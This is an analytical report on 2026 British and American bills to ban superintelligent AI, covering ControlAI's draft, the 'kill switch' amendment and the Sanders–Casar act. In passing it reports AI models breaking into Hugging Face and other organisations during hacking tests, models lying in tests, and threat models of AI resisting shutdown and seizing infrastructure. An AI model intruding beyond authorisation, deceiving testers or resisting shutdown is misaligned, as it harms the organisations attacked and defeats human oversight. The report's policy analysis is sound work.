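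Parallel Parliament's record of that debate (2026) shows that peers who shared his fears disagreed about the remedy. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding international regulation "our only hope", and the Bishop of Hereford also supported one. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative former security minister, thought a moratorium highly desirable but out of reach while Donald Trump was president. She wanted researchers to tell the government what they were working on, and companies to report on their use of AI and submit to audits. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, concluded after talking to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He proposed an ethics commission, a consultation on regulating general-purpose AI, and a possible legal duty on companies to open their models to AISI for testing.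 Labour's Lord Stevenson hoped the minister would confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

Tarassenko's objection is harder to answer than Stevenson's because Tarassenko wanted stronger rules. His proposals would also have met the call for binding regulation in ControlAI's statement better than a moratorium that Britain could not impose alone.

The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, instead argued for the government that Britain could best protect itself from future harms by pursuing its ambition to lead the world in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). This strategy might give Britain more influence over how others build AI, but it doesn't settle what Britain would do if a foreign company built something nobody could control.

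### What ministers said about superintelligence

Three days before his debate, Hunt had asked Lloyd at question time how the government planned to regulate superintelligence. She replied that people still disagreed about its definition and "whether it is achievable" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). This gave ministers a reason to wait, since it is hard to legislate for something that may be impossible.

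Luciana Berger got a slightly fuller answer on 3 February, after asking when the government expected superintelligence and how it would affect Britain. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said some experts believed that AI might surpass human abilities by 2030, and that this would have a significant effect on Britain's economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Berger then thanked him for indicating that superintelligence was expected within the next couple of years, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence*. But Leong had only reported what some experts believed, and 2030 was four years away.

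Still, a minister had linked superintelligence with national security on the official record, which was part of what ControlAI wanted. In another exchange, published in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government told peers that AISI was tracking AI capabilities that would test the limits of human control. Ministers were funding this work but declined to say what they would do if AISI found such capabilities.

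### A power to shut down data centres

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley and a ControlAI supporter, tabled an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. lgonza reports that Sobel drafted it with ControlAI's input. Using a government bill was sensible because ministers had already found parliamentary time for it. The amendment's official name was new clause 12 (NC12), but ControlAI and the press called it the "kill switch".

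The full text is in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. The clause would have allowed regulations that let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something had compromised the security or operation of a network that the bill covers.
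2. An AI system used or deployed by a data centre had caused the problem or contributed to it.
3. The problem posed a catastrophic risk, meaning that it was reasonably likely to contribute to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Within seven days of ordering a shutdown, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and try to arrange a debate. Operators of AI data centres would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown required, keep a secure line open to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would be an offence. If officials closed a site because of a suspected offence, its operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or award compensation.

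Speaking in Westminster Hall on 2 June, Sobel said the switch would cover two threats, AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligence in British data centres. He also said ministers could act on sufficient evidence that something *will* go wrong (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). His text was narrower. It required that a network had already been compromised, and it applied only to AI already available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A company could train a superintelligence in a British data centre without meeting either condition if it did not release the system and no network had yet been compromised.

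ControlAI also overstated what the clause would do. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment defines superintelligence and might have been the first law anywhere to do so. The wording it quotes comes from a subsection that would require ministers to report every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency. One cause they would have to consider is AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upset international stability, "including systems described as 'superintelligent AI'". The subsection names superintelligence as an example of a wider group but doesn't define it, and the shutdown power doesn't depend on it.

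The six-monthly report may nonetheless have been the most useful part for the campaign. The clause provided that regulations "may" create the shutdown power, so a reluctant minister could have never written them. But the report was compulsory, so every future government would have had to say something about superintelligence twice a year.

### The sponsors

Eleven MPs added their names to Sobel's. Seven were Labour: Chris Bloore, Dawn Butler, Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman, John McDonnell, Samantha Niblett and John Whitby. The others were the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, and Iqbal Mohamed. At least four of the twelve had signed ControlAI's statement: Sobel, McDonnell, Swayne and Lake. Mohamed was not on ControlAI's list.

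Most of the 44 MPs on ControlAI's public list did not sponsor NC12, the first legislative text on superintelligence that the group's supporters in the Commons could put their names to. Even if every sponsor except Mohamed was on the list, they would make up only a quarter of it. Some of the others had good reasons not to sponsor the amendment, since an MP can support regulation without wanting a minister to be able to switch off data centres.

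The sponsors were a mixed group. McDonnell, Leishman and Duncan-Jordan had all temporarily lost the Labour whip after rebelling over benefits. Freeman was a former science minister and the recent victim of a deepfake. Duncan-Jordan and Lake had both spoken in the December debate, which Butler chaired. For the Labour sponsors, adding their names to an amendment that ministers hadn't adopted was a small act of independence that carried no formal penalty.

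### How the amendment ended

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June, three months after Sobel tabled it, together with proposals on food supply chains, electoral registers, supermarkets and Chinese-made components. According to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Sobel had sat in the chamber for two hours before he spoke.

NC12 never came to a vote. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three proposals that were voted on, all of which the government defeated. A proposed strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology lost by 255 votes to 77, and a proposed register of hostile foreign powers lost by 258 to 151. A proposed ban on sharing information with countries that cannot guarantee a fair trial lost by 246 to 162. The House then passed the bill without a division.

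There is therefore no record of how signatories would have voted on the kill switch. The three divisions don't show this either, because none was about superintelligence or emergency shutdowns. Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) shows that Sobel sponsored the fair-trial amendment. The amendment came from backbenchers of both main parties, so a proposal could get a vote that day without a party leadership's backing.

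A vote on NC12 would almost certainly have failed, since the closest of the three lost by 84 votes. It might have embarrassed the campaign by showing how few MPs supported it, but it would also have shown which of the 25 Labour signatories were willing to defy the whip.

The idea returned in the Lords, where Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems and data centres. Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who advises the law firm DLA Piper on AI regulation, had spoken in Hunt's debate. He called the powers a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. Ministers could use them to close a data centre in Slough, but the powers would not reach a model running in Virginia, even if British hospitals and banks depended on it.

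Peers were still working through the bill in early September, when officials issued UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026). They were meeting in Grand Committee, where there are no formal votes and a single objection blocks an amendment, so the government could stop any change it opposed. The government had not added a shutdown power of its own, and by the end of the summer neither House had voted on one. Sobel introduced a separate bill in September.

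### July: a new government and a narrower request

On 16 July peers asked about AI legislation again. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records questions about copyright, schools, autonomous weapons and job cuts, but nobody mentioned superintelligence or extinction. One peer pointed out that AISI has no power to make companies cooperate and asked when regulation would come. The minister replied that the government would "legislate where we need to", sector by sector. Another peer asked whether Britain would follow Australia and adopt mandatory AI standards, and she said a context-specific approach was right. The bill she announced was the regulation for growth bill.

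Near the end, a peer asked whether an AI bill would solve the problem of inconsistent rules. The minister said the government would keep looking for gaps in the law and "act if we need to". The minister did not rule out a bill, but gave no date and did not say what would count as a need. Ministers had said much the same in December. In seven months the campaign had persuaded them to discuss superintelligence in public, but not to promise a law, give AISI legal powers or support a moratorium.

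Later that month Berger became the public face of a new ControlAI campaign, which Yuval Noah Harari endorsed. The timing helped the campaign, because OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Berger told Ahmed she "could not believe how far down I had to scroll" to find news of the attack. The campaign now asked the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. Ahmed reported that more than 125 lawmakers backed this request. Most of them probably would, but the text they had signed does not mention formal recognition.

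Ministers would find it easier to grant recognition than to legislate. In January, Fairfax had asked them for more, both to recognise an extinction threat and to ban superintelligence in Britain. Berger still wanted global regulation, which she said would be difficult but "must urgently be the goal".

Berger welcomed the new prime minister's decision to let his AI minister attend cabinet, though the minister could argue there for faster growth as easily as for safeguards. Ministers were already happy to meet her other request, for serious investment in British AI. In December, Narayan had told MPs about a sovereign AI unit with almost £500 million to spend.

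## The UK bill of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), OpenAI later found that the models had also used publicly exposed login details on other services. Fortune reported that a second firm, Modal, knew of attempts by the same agent. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised the infrastructure of three organisations. The models had reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluator, and don't seem to have set out to escape. Mondaq notes that Meta reported similar incidents. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, announced his resignation, claiming that "no other human activity poses this level of danger" and that the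 people building AI think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. UnHerd (2026) points out that Sobel had introduced his bill the day before, so the resignation publicised the bill but can't have prompted it. The incidents didn't prompt the drafting either, because ControlAI had a full text by May.

### Sobel's case to the Commons

Sobel announced the bill in a July article for PoliticsHome, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, where he described the Hugging Face attack as an early warning shot. He cited Geoffrey Irving, until recently AISI's chief scientific officer, who had said that the best plan was not to build superintelligent AI yet. Sobel wrote that the bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement", but thought it would make the government face the threat.

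Sobel presented the bill on Tuesday 8 September under the ten-minute rule. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists his motion after Treasury questions, an urgent question and ministerial statements. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* has the longest extracts from the speech. Sobel told MPs that "no company, government or individual" knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control. He said it would not be a tool, because it could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He warned that if someone built it in Britain, it would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. He also said that the country needed to "take back control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union. This presented the ban as a matter of sovereignty, which might appeal to the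 Conservative and Reform MPs whom ControlAI had mostly failed to recruit.

One of his claims was too strong. According to UnHerd, he said the heads of AI companies put the chance that AI "ends all human life between 10-25%". The range matches one that a single chief executive, Amodei, gave in a 2023 interview, but Amodei was estimating the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, which many people might survive.

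Timandra Harkness, a broadcaster writing for UnHerd, called attempts to prevent self-improving AI futile. She noted that a fire at one electricity substation had closed Heathrow, and wanted the government to make infrastructure more resilient instead. Britain should probably do that whether or not Sobel's bill passes. But better substations would be little help against a system that could keep looking for new weaknesses, so her proposal addresses a milder threat than the one Sobel described.

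The government refused to back the bill before Sobel had presented it, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The government said the bill wasn't the "right approach", but that it was "exploring" narrower action on risks to national security. The Commons then let Sobel bring in the bill and scheduled its second reading for 13 November.

### Which text is before Parliament

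ControlAI drafted the bill and published its text on 7 September, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). ControlAI's page *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, with helping to write it. It is unclear whether Parliament has printed this or any other text of the bill. According to Parallel Parliament, a bill at this stage has a short title and a long title, which summarises its purpose, but its sponsor may not have tabled anything more. Parliament lists it as the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, while ControlAI's draft is called the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

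A copy of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* from 22 May 2026 has 42 sections. ControlAI may have revised it over the summer. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted in September has "capability" where the May copy has "capabilities". The purpose and the rest of the definition are the same.

### Superintelligence and its precursors

In section 3 of the bill, ControlAI defines superintelligence as an AI system that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain authorities, namely the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. Section 2's definition of an AI system would include many spam filters, because it covers any system that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify.

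Neither section mentions intelligence or compares the system with people. A system that could only hack would be a superintelligence if it could put police forces out of action and so seriously damage the country's security, but even a system that outclassed every living scientist would need to be capable of comparable harm to count as one. Courts would not have to decide what "smarter than humans" means, but they would have to decide what a system can do, possibly before it has done anything. ControlAI doesn't define serious damage. Section 3 also doesn't require the system to act on its own, so if a hostile state could use a hacking model to get past British defences, a prosecutor could argue that the model was a superintelligence even though it only followed instructions.

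Most of the draft deals with precursors, which ControlAI divides into three types. The Home Secretary would be the minister in charge, and would have to list certain precursors in regulations but could add others later.

| Precursor | Meaning | What the Home Secretary must list | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to building superintelligence | Computing power from chips designed mainly for AI | Major suppliers keep records of their customers |
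| Skill | An ability whose growth suggests that a system is approaching superintelligence | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving it |
| Accelerant | A research aim that would make superintelligence much easier to build | AI research done largely by AI systems themselves | A ban |

The rules on computing power are the lightest. The Home Secretary would designate the largest suppliers, which would have to record who used their chips, how much and, as far as the suppliers knew, for what purpose. Every supplier, designated or not, would have to report customers it suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. ControlAI set no limit on the size of a training run and left out the licences it had earlier proposed for runs above 10^25 FLOP.

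A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently", which includes cases where people merely supply resources, carry out the system's directions or give nominal approval. The definitions are otherwise broad. ControlAI's definition of dangerous technologies includes any vehicle "capable of causing physical harm", which describes every car, although a court might also require the technology to pose a substantial risk to public safety. An automated trading system could have the skill of acquiring money.

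The test for automated AI research may be easier to get round. Under section 6, an AI system works autonomously if it shapes the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. ControlAI ruled out nominal approval for skills but not here. A company might therefore stay within the law by having an employee click "approve" before each round of experiments, even if the employee didn't understand them.

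### The offences

Section 7, which contains the main offences, would make it a crime to take part intentionally in activities designed to develop a superintelligence or to make developing one easier. ControlAI treats anything designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill as making development easier, so the prosecution would not need to show that a company wanted a superintelligence. A company could not defend itself by saying that it meant to produce benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was an offshoot of other research.

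Section 8 would also make it a crime to be reckless about the risk of developing a superintelligence or helping to develop one. The prosecution would have to prove that the risk was substantial and that the accused either gave it too little thought or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. If a precursor skill had materially improved, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. ControlAI doesn't say whether the accused could rebut this. The prosecution would still have to prove the unreasonable behaviour, but breaking the Home Secretary's rules on precautions would usually be enough, provided the breach was connected with the risk.

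Section 13 describes those rules, which would require developers to filter their training data, avoid rewarding behaviour that builds the four skills, and manage other abilities that might carry over to them. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threats they address and why they restrict no more than necessary. ControlAI tells courts to ignore any further precautions meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence after someone has built it, so a laboratory couldn't excuse itself by pointing to a very secure building.

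Deploying or operating a superintelligence would be a separate offence. The prohibitions would bind the Crown, and ControlAI made no exception for the armed forces or the intelligence services. The ban has no end date and no conditions for lifting it, so Parliament would have to repeal or amend it before anyone could legally build a superintelligence, even one that scientists agreed was safe. People who signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement because the ban it called for was conditional might therefore object to this draft.

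### Penalties and powers

Individuals who develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence, or who automate AI research, could go to prison for life. Companies could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, the same formula as in the Online Safety Act. ControlAI adds a daily fine for companies that don't stop. The court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware, and in most cases order their destruction.

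Employees could be guilty along with their company if they were partly responsible for the offence or took part in it. To defend themselves, they would have to show all three of the following: that they did not intend to do prohibited work, could not reasonably have known they were doing it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. This is a heavy burden for a junior engineer. ControlAI tries to lighten it by telling courts to consider a person's seniority when sentencing, and by requiring the Home Secretary to set up schemes for whistleblowers and for companies that report their own accidents.

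Inspectors could enter business premises and test a model without letting the company watch. If a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could also order a company to stop work for up to six months at a time, even if it had not broken the law. Unlike Sobel's "kill switch" amendment, this emergency power would let the government intervene while a company was still training a model.

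### Agreement with other countries

Section 32 would oblige the Home Secretary to "seek to secure" a worldwide prohibition. Ministers would have to try, but nobody could punish them for failing. ControlAI's text does require an international meeting of ministers in each half of the year and an annual report to Parliament, the first of which would set out Britain's negotiating aims. The government would have to work with the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Ministers could include other countries, such as China, if they thought it appropriate. This is an odd order of priority, because the treaty could not work without China.

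Until there was such a treaty, the ban would cover only work with a substantial part of its steps in the UK. A company that trained a superintelligence entirely in Texas would commit no offence. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could be liable even if its chips were abroad, because ControlAI counts organisational and technical steps as well as computation. DeepMind could avoid the law by moving its most advanced research to America. Britain would then lose those jobs and most of its direct control over the research, while the danger to British people would be much the same.

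### A worked example: hacking for defence

Suppose the Home Secretary has already issued the regulations, and a British security company with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion trains a model to find and exploit software flaws. Clients hire the company to attack their systems so that they can fix the flaws before criminals find them.

Section 5 comes first because it determines whether the model has a precursor skill. Hacking counts as one if the system can independently gain unauthorised access. The clients have authorised these attacks, but ControlAI defines the skill by what a system is able to do, and the model could do the same to someone who hadn't authorised it. For the same reason, having an employee supervise every attack wouldn't help if the model could manage without one.

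The company designed the training to make the model better at hacking. Under section 7, if the improvement was material, the company has intentionally facilitated the development of superintelligence, even if it never considered superintelligence. It cannot rely on its defensive purpose, because ControlAI rules out a defence based on benefits "of any kind". The company's best argument is that the improvement was too small to be material, which would be harder to make if it had advertised a large improvement.

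Prosecutors would need section 8 only if they couldn't prove intention, for instance if the company was building a general programming assistant that turned out to be good at hacking. The court would presume a substantial risk from the improvement alone, and the company's precautions would then decide the case. A developer of programming tools could filter its data and avoid rewarding attacks. A company that sells hacking could hardly do either, because it is paid to train its models in the skill that ControlAI wants developers to remove.

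Section 17 sets the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of annual turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore be fined up to £1 billion. It could also be fined up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or about £1.37 million, for each day the offence continues, which comes to about £123 million over 90 days. Its managers and engineers could face life imprisonment, and the court would confiscate the model. The £18 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below £180 million, so a start-up with annual sales of £2 million could be fined up to nine times that amount.

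ControlAI deliberately includes hacking in the draft because a system needs to hack to escape and spread. But the draft has no exemption for defenders, who need to know what attackers' models can do. A defending company could keep using its existing model, as long as that model was not a superintelligence, but attackers abroad would keep improving theirs.

### Whether the draft would catch today's systems

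The models that broke into Hugging Face did so with nobody directing them, so they almost certainly had the hacking skill in section 5. Having a precursor skill is not an offence. The models probably did not meet the bill's definition of superintelligence, since they got past one company's defences, and neutralising the police or the armed forces is much harder. But a model that can break into a company might also break into a government department, and ControlAI leaves it to the courts to decide how much damage is serious. The draft has no exemption for existing models. If a court decided that one of them qualified as superintelligence, operating it intentionally in Britain would be a crime from three months after the bill became law.

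The bill is much more likely to cover successors to today's models. Developers train general models to write better code, and a model that gets better at writing code usually gets better at breaking it. Any material gain in that ability would trigger the presumption of substantial risk, and the developer would then depend on rules about precautions that the Home Secretary had yet to write. Strict rules could stop general-purpose AI development in Britain, while lenient ones might allow most of it to continue. ControlAI asks for rules proportionate to the risk, which leaves ministers a lot of room to be strict or lenient.

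Ball's worry that a law against superintelligence would also cover lesser systems therefore applies more to the precursor clauses than to the definition. Supporters of a ban consider this breadth necessary, because a law that took effect only after someone had built a superintelligence would be too late. But with it, the draft would affect next year's products as well as the uncontrollable machine described in Sobel's speech.

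### Faults in the drafting

The May copy has several mistaken cross-references, and a few would matter in court. ControlAI's draft sets a fine for offences under section 13(7), but that subsection covers the Home Secretary's duty to review an assessment. The offence of ignoring the required precautions is in section 13(9), so on a literal reading it has no penalty of its own. Whistleblowers get immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, but the crime of developing superintelligence is in Part 2.

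The most serious problem is the word "material". ControlAI defines a material improvement as one that an expert would consider a meaningful increase in the skill, but only "for the purposes of this section", meaning section 13. Sections 7 and 8 use the same phrase without defining it, although a life sentence could depend on what it means.

The bill also has minor errors in its cross-references. Two subsections of section 6 refer to themselves, apparently because ControlAI misplaced an earlier provision. Sections 18 and 25 cite section 14(1), but section 14 has no subsections. Section 25 also treats section 12(9), which gives the Home Secretary a power, as a duty on companies, and section 34 refers to section 36 for a definition that is in section 35.

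The timetable also has a gap, because the offences would begin three months after the bill became law but the Home Secretary would have six months to create the schemes for whistleblowers and self-reporting. MPs could correct all of this in committee, and ControlAI may have corrected some of it before September.

### The letter of 11 September

Three days after Sobel's speech, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill. They also asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and to build "a coalition of the willing" against the threat. ControlAI published the letter and the Guardian reported it first, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026).

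The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the SNP, among other parties, and included 15 former ministers. Stan names John McDonnell, Lord Goldsmith, Baroness Foster, Lord Butler and the broadcaster and peer Floella Benjamin. Several of them had signed ControlAI's earlier statement, but this letter went further by endorsing a particular bill whose purpose is a ban, so it meets lgonza's standard for a high commitment.

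Signing was still fairly low-risk because no vote was imminent and the Labour MPs were asking their leader to change his mind without defying the whip. It is also unclear how many signatories had read the 42-section draft. A signatory could sincerely want to outlaw superintelligence and be surprised to learn that the text might also outlaw a better tool for testing a bank's security.

Burnham's government answered that the bill was not the right approach, Stan reports, repeating its position of 8 September. It was exploring targeted measures on national security that might satisfy some of the signatories, but it hadn't said what they were or promised to legislate for them.

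### The second reading on 13 November

The bill had little chance of a debate. As of 25 October, it was 12th of 28 private members' bills on the UK Parliament's list for Friday 13 November. Bills on homes and planning, cancer care, the health of coastal communities, lottery licences and the debts of developing countries were ahead of it. The Commons normally sits for five hours on these Fridays, and the first two or three bills usually take up all of that time.

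After an objection, the sponsor can name another Friday and try again. A record on Westminster Brief shows this happening to a series of bills in 2025, including a Multi-Storey Car Parks (Safety) Bill. A bill of the same name was 25th on the list for 13 November 2026.

No available record shows what happened to Sobel's bill that day. It is very unlikely to have passed its second reading, because the government opposed it and needed only one MP to object. The UK Parliament's list for Friday 4 December does not include it, though 15 of the other bills from the November list are there. Sobel may have chosen a later date, so the bill's absence doesn't mean he had given it up.

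## The American bill, and campaigns in Canada and Germany

On 3 September 2026, five days before Sobel presented his bill in London, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced an American one. Sanders is an independent from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released by Sanders's office, they promised a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, presented the British and American bills as part of the same movement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act reached the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493 and the House of Representatives a day later as H.R. 10538.

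Sanders argued for the ban in response to the company leaders who had just called for pacing. When you are racing towards a cliff, he said, "you don't just ease up on the gas pedal. You hit the brakes." Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he added, in a call with reporters, that if the industry's own leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He feared a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic.

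### Two definitions in three weeks

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could be easily modified to do so. Chatbots already match most people at translation, programming and exam questions, so a court might have found that some products already on sale were illegal.

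By 23 September the wording was narrower. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that meets either test would be illegal.

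This is still a much lower threshold than the October 2025 statement's, which was AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The sponsors' summary also doesn't specify which humans the AI is compared with. An AI could be better than an average adult in most domains years before it was better than every specialist, and the brilliant mathematician that Ball imagined would quite likely be banned. The second test is closer to the one in ControlAI's UK draft.

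The bill's ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing a superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The ban is permanent, whereas the prohibition in the October statement could be lifted with scientific consensus and public support.

Casar also told reporters that the bill would ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists among these the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, read the official summary as treating self-modification only as a warning sign for regulators to watch for. The difference matters because today's models may already have some of these characteristics. Researchers have caught models lying in tests, and the sponsors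 claim in their press release that AI can already create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. If they are right and the precursor ban is as strict as Casar described, it would apply first to existing models.

### What the threshold would catch

The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. ControlAI once proposed that Britain require developers to get a licence at the same threshold, and the EU's AI Act uses it to identify models that may pose systemic risks. Companies that sell in Europe therefore already have to work out which of their models exceed it.

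An Nvidia H100, a chip many companies use for training, performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. Ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in about a month. Renting them at $2 to $3 per chip-hour would cost $14–21 million, which most universities could not afford but a successful start-up easily could.

Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. The current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly used far more, although the companies don't publish the figures. The pause would therefore stop work on the general-purpose systems that most people know. DeepSeek-R1, at roughly 4 × 10^24, would have been exempt, although it was one of the best models when it came out.

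That gap would grow, because at the rate of progress Scher and colleagues cite, a model that needs 10^25 operations now would need about 10^24 in two years. A fixed threshold would then miss systems as capable as those it catches today. Rules based on abilities, such as the precursor ban, could cover some of those systems, but regulators would have to find and test them first.

ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, called the proposal "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He was responding to the announcement, three weeks before the sponsors introduced the bill. His objection is stronger against the pause than against the ban, because the pause would hold back the next generation of ordinary general-purpose models. Casar replied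 that the bill leaves most AI alone and that he too was excited about medical breakthroughs.

### A Department of Artificial Intelligence

Stan reports that the pause would end once a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This could easily take more than a year. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its founding law in 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies. The AI department would have to recruit scarce specialists, many from the companies it would regulate, and federal rules usually go through a long period of public comment.

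The condition also gives the president unusual power. A president could stop AI by leaving posts empty to prolong the pause indefinitely, or speed it up by filling the posts with allies and approving weak rules.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A board of scientific and technical advisers would support the department.

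The bill would ban one kind of AI and require licenses for the kind just below it. The licensing system resembles the drug regulator that Tegmark described in his debate with Ball, and Ball's worry that interest groups could capture such a regulator applies here too.

Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide, this would apply to reckless violations by certain company decision-makers and by individuals acting on their own. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property and lose their authorisation to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

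The new department would work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence worldwide, and the United States would use tools such as export controls to prevent other countries from building it. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause at home before there is an international agreement. The bill doesn't resolve this objection, because American companies would have to stop immediately even though an international agreement would be only a policy goal.

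ControlAI's UK draft is based on harm to national security, sets no limit on computing power and leaves most details to the Home Secretary. The American bill adds a comparison with human ability, stops large training runs automatically and creates a new department to decide what comes next. Under the UK draft, a junior engineer could in principle go to prison for life, while the American sentences are shorter and appear to target the people in charge. Companies could more easily predict whether the American pause applied to them, because they can count operations in advance. The UK draft could cover a small but dangerous system that falls below the American threshold.

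### Support from inside the companies

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or disastrously, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely result if development continues as it is. Employees took a bigger risk by endorsing the bill than by signing July's pacing letter, because their own executives had also signed the letter, and the bill would stop much of their employers' work.

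Some people who share the sponsors' fears declined to back them. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. On the day of the launch, Ro Khanna, a progressive Democrat, called for an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

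### Whether Bannon and Beck brought any Republicans

The lead sponsors are an independent and a Democrat, and their press release lists no cosponsors. There is no sign that Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck or the other conservatives who signed the October 2025 statement persuaded a Republican legislator to support a ban.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that Bannon and Sanders both oppose data centres. In March 2026 Sanders, joined by Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, had introduced a bill to stop the construction of new ones until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI, according to the text published by the U.S. Senate (2026). The bill begins by citing the warnings of Hinton and Bengio, the 2023 pause letter and the October 2025 statement. But people can object to a data centre because of noise, electricity prices or water use,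 and a Republican voter who agrees with Sanders about those may have no opinion on superintelligence.

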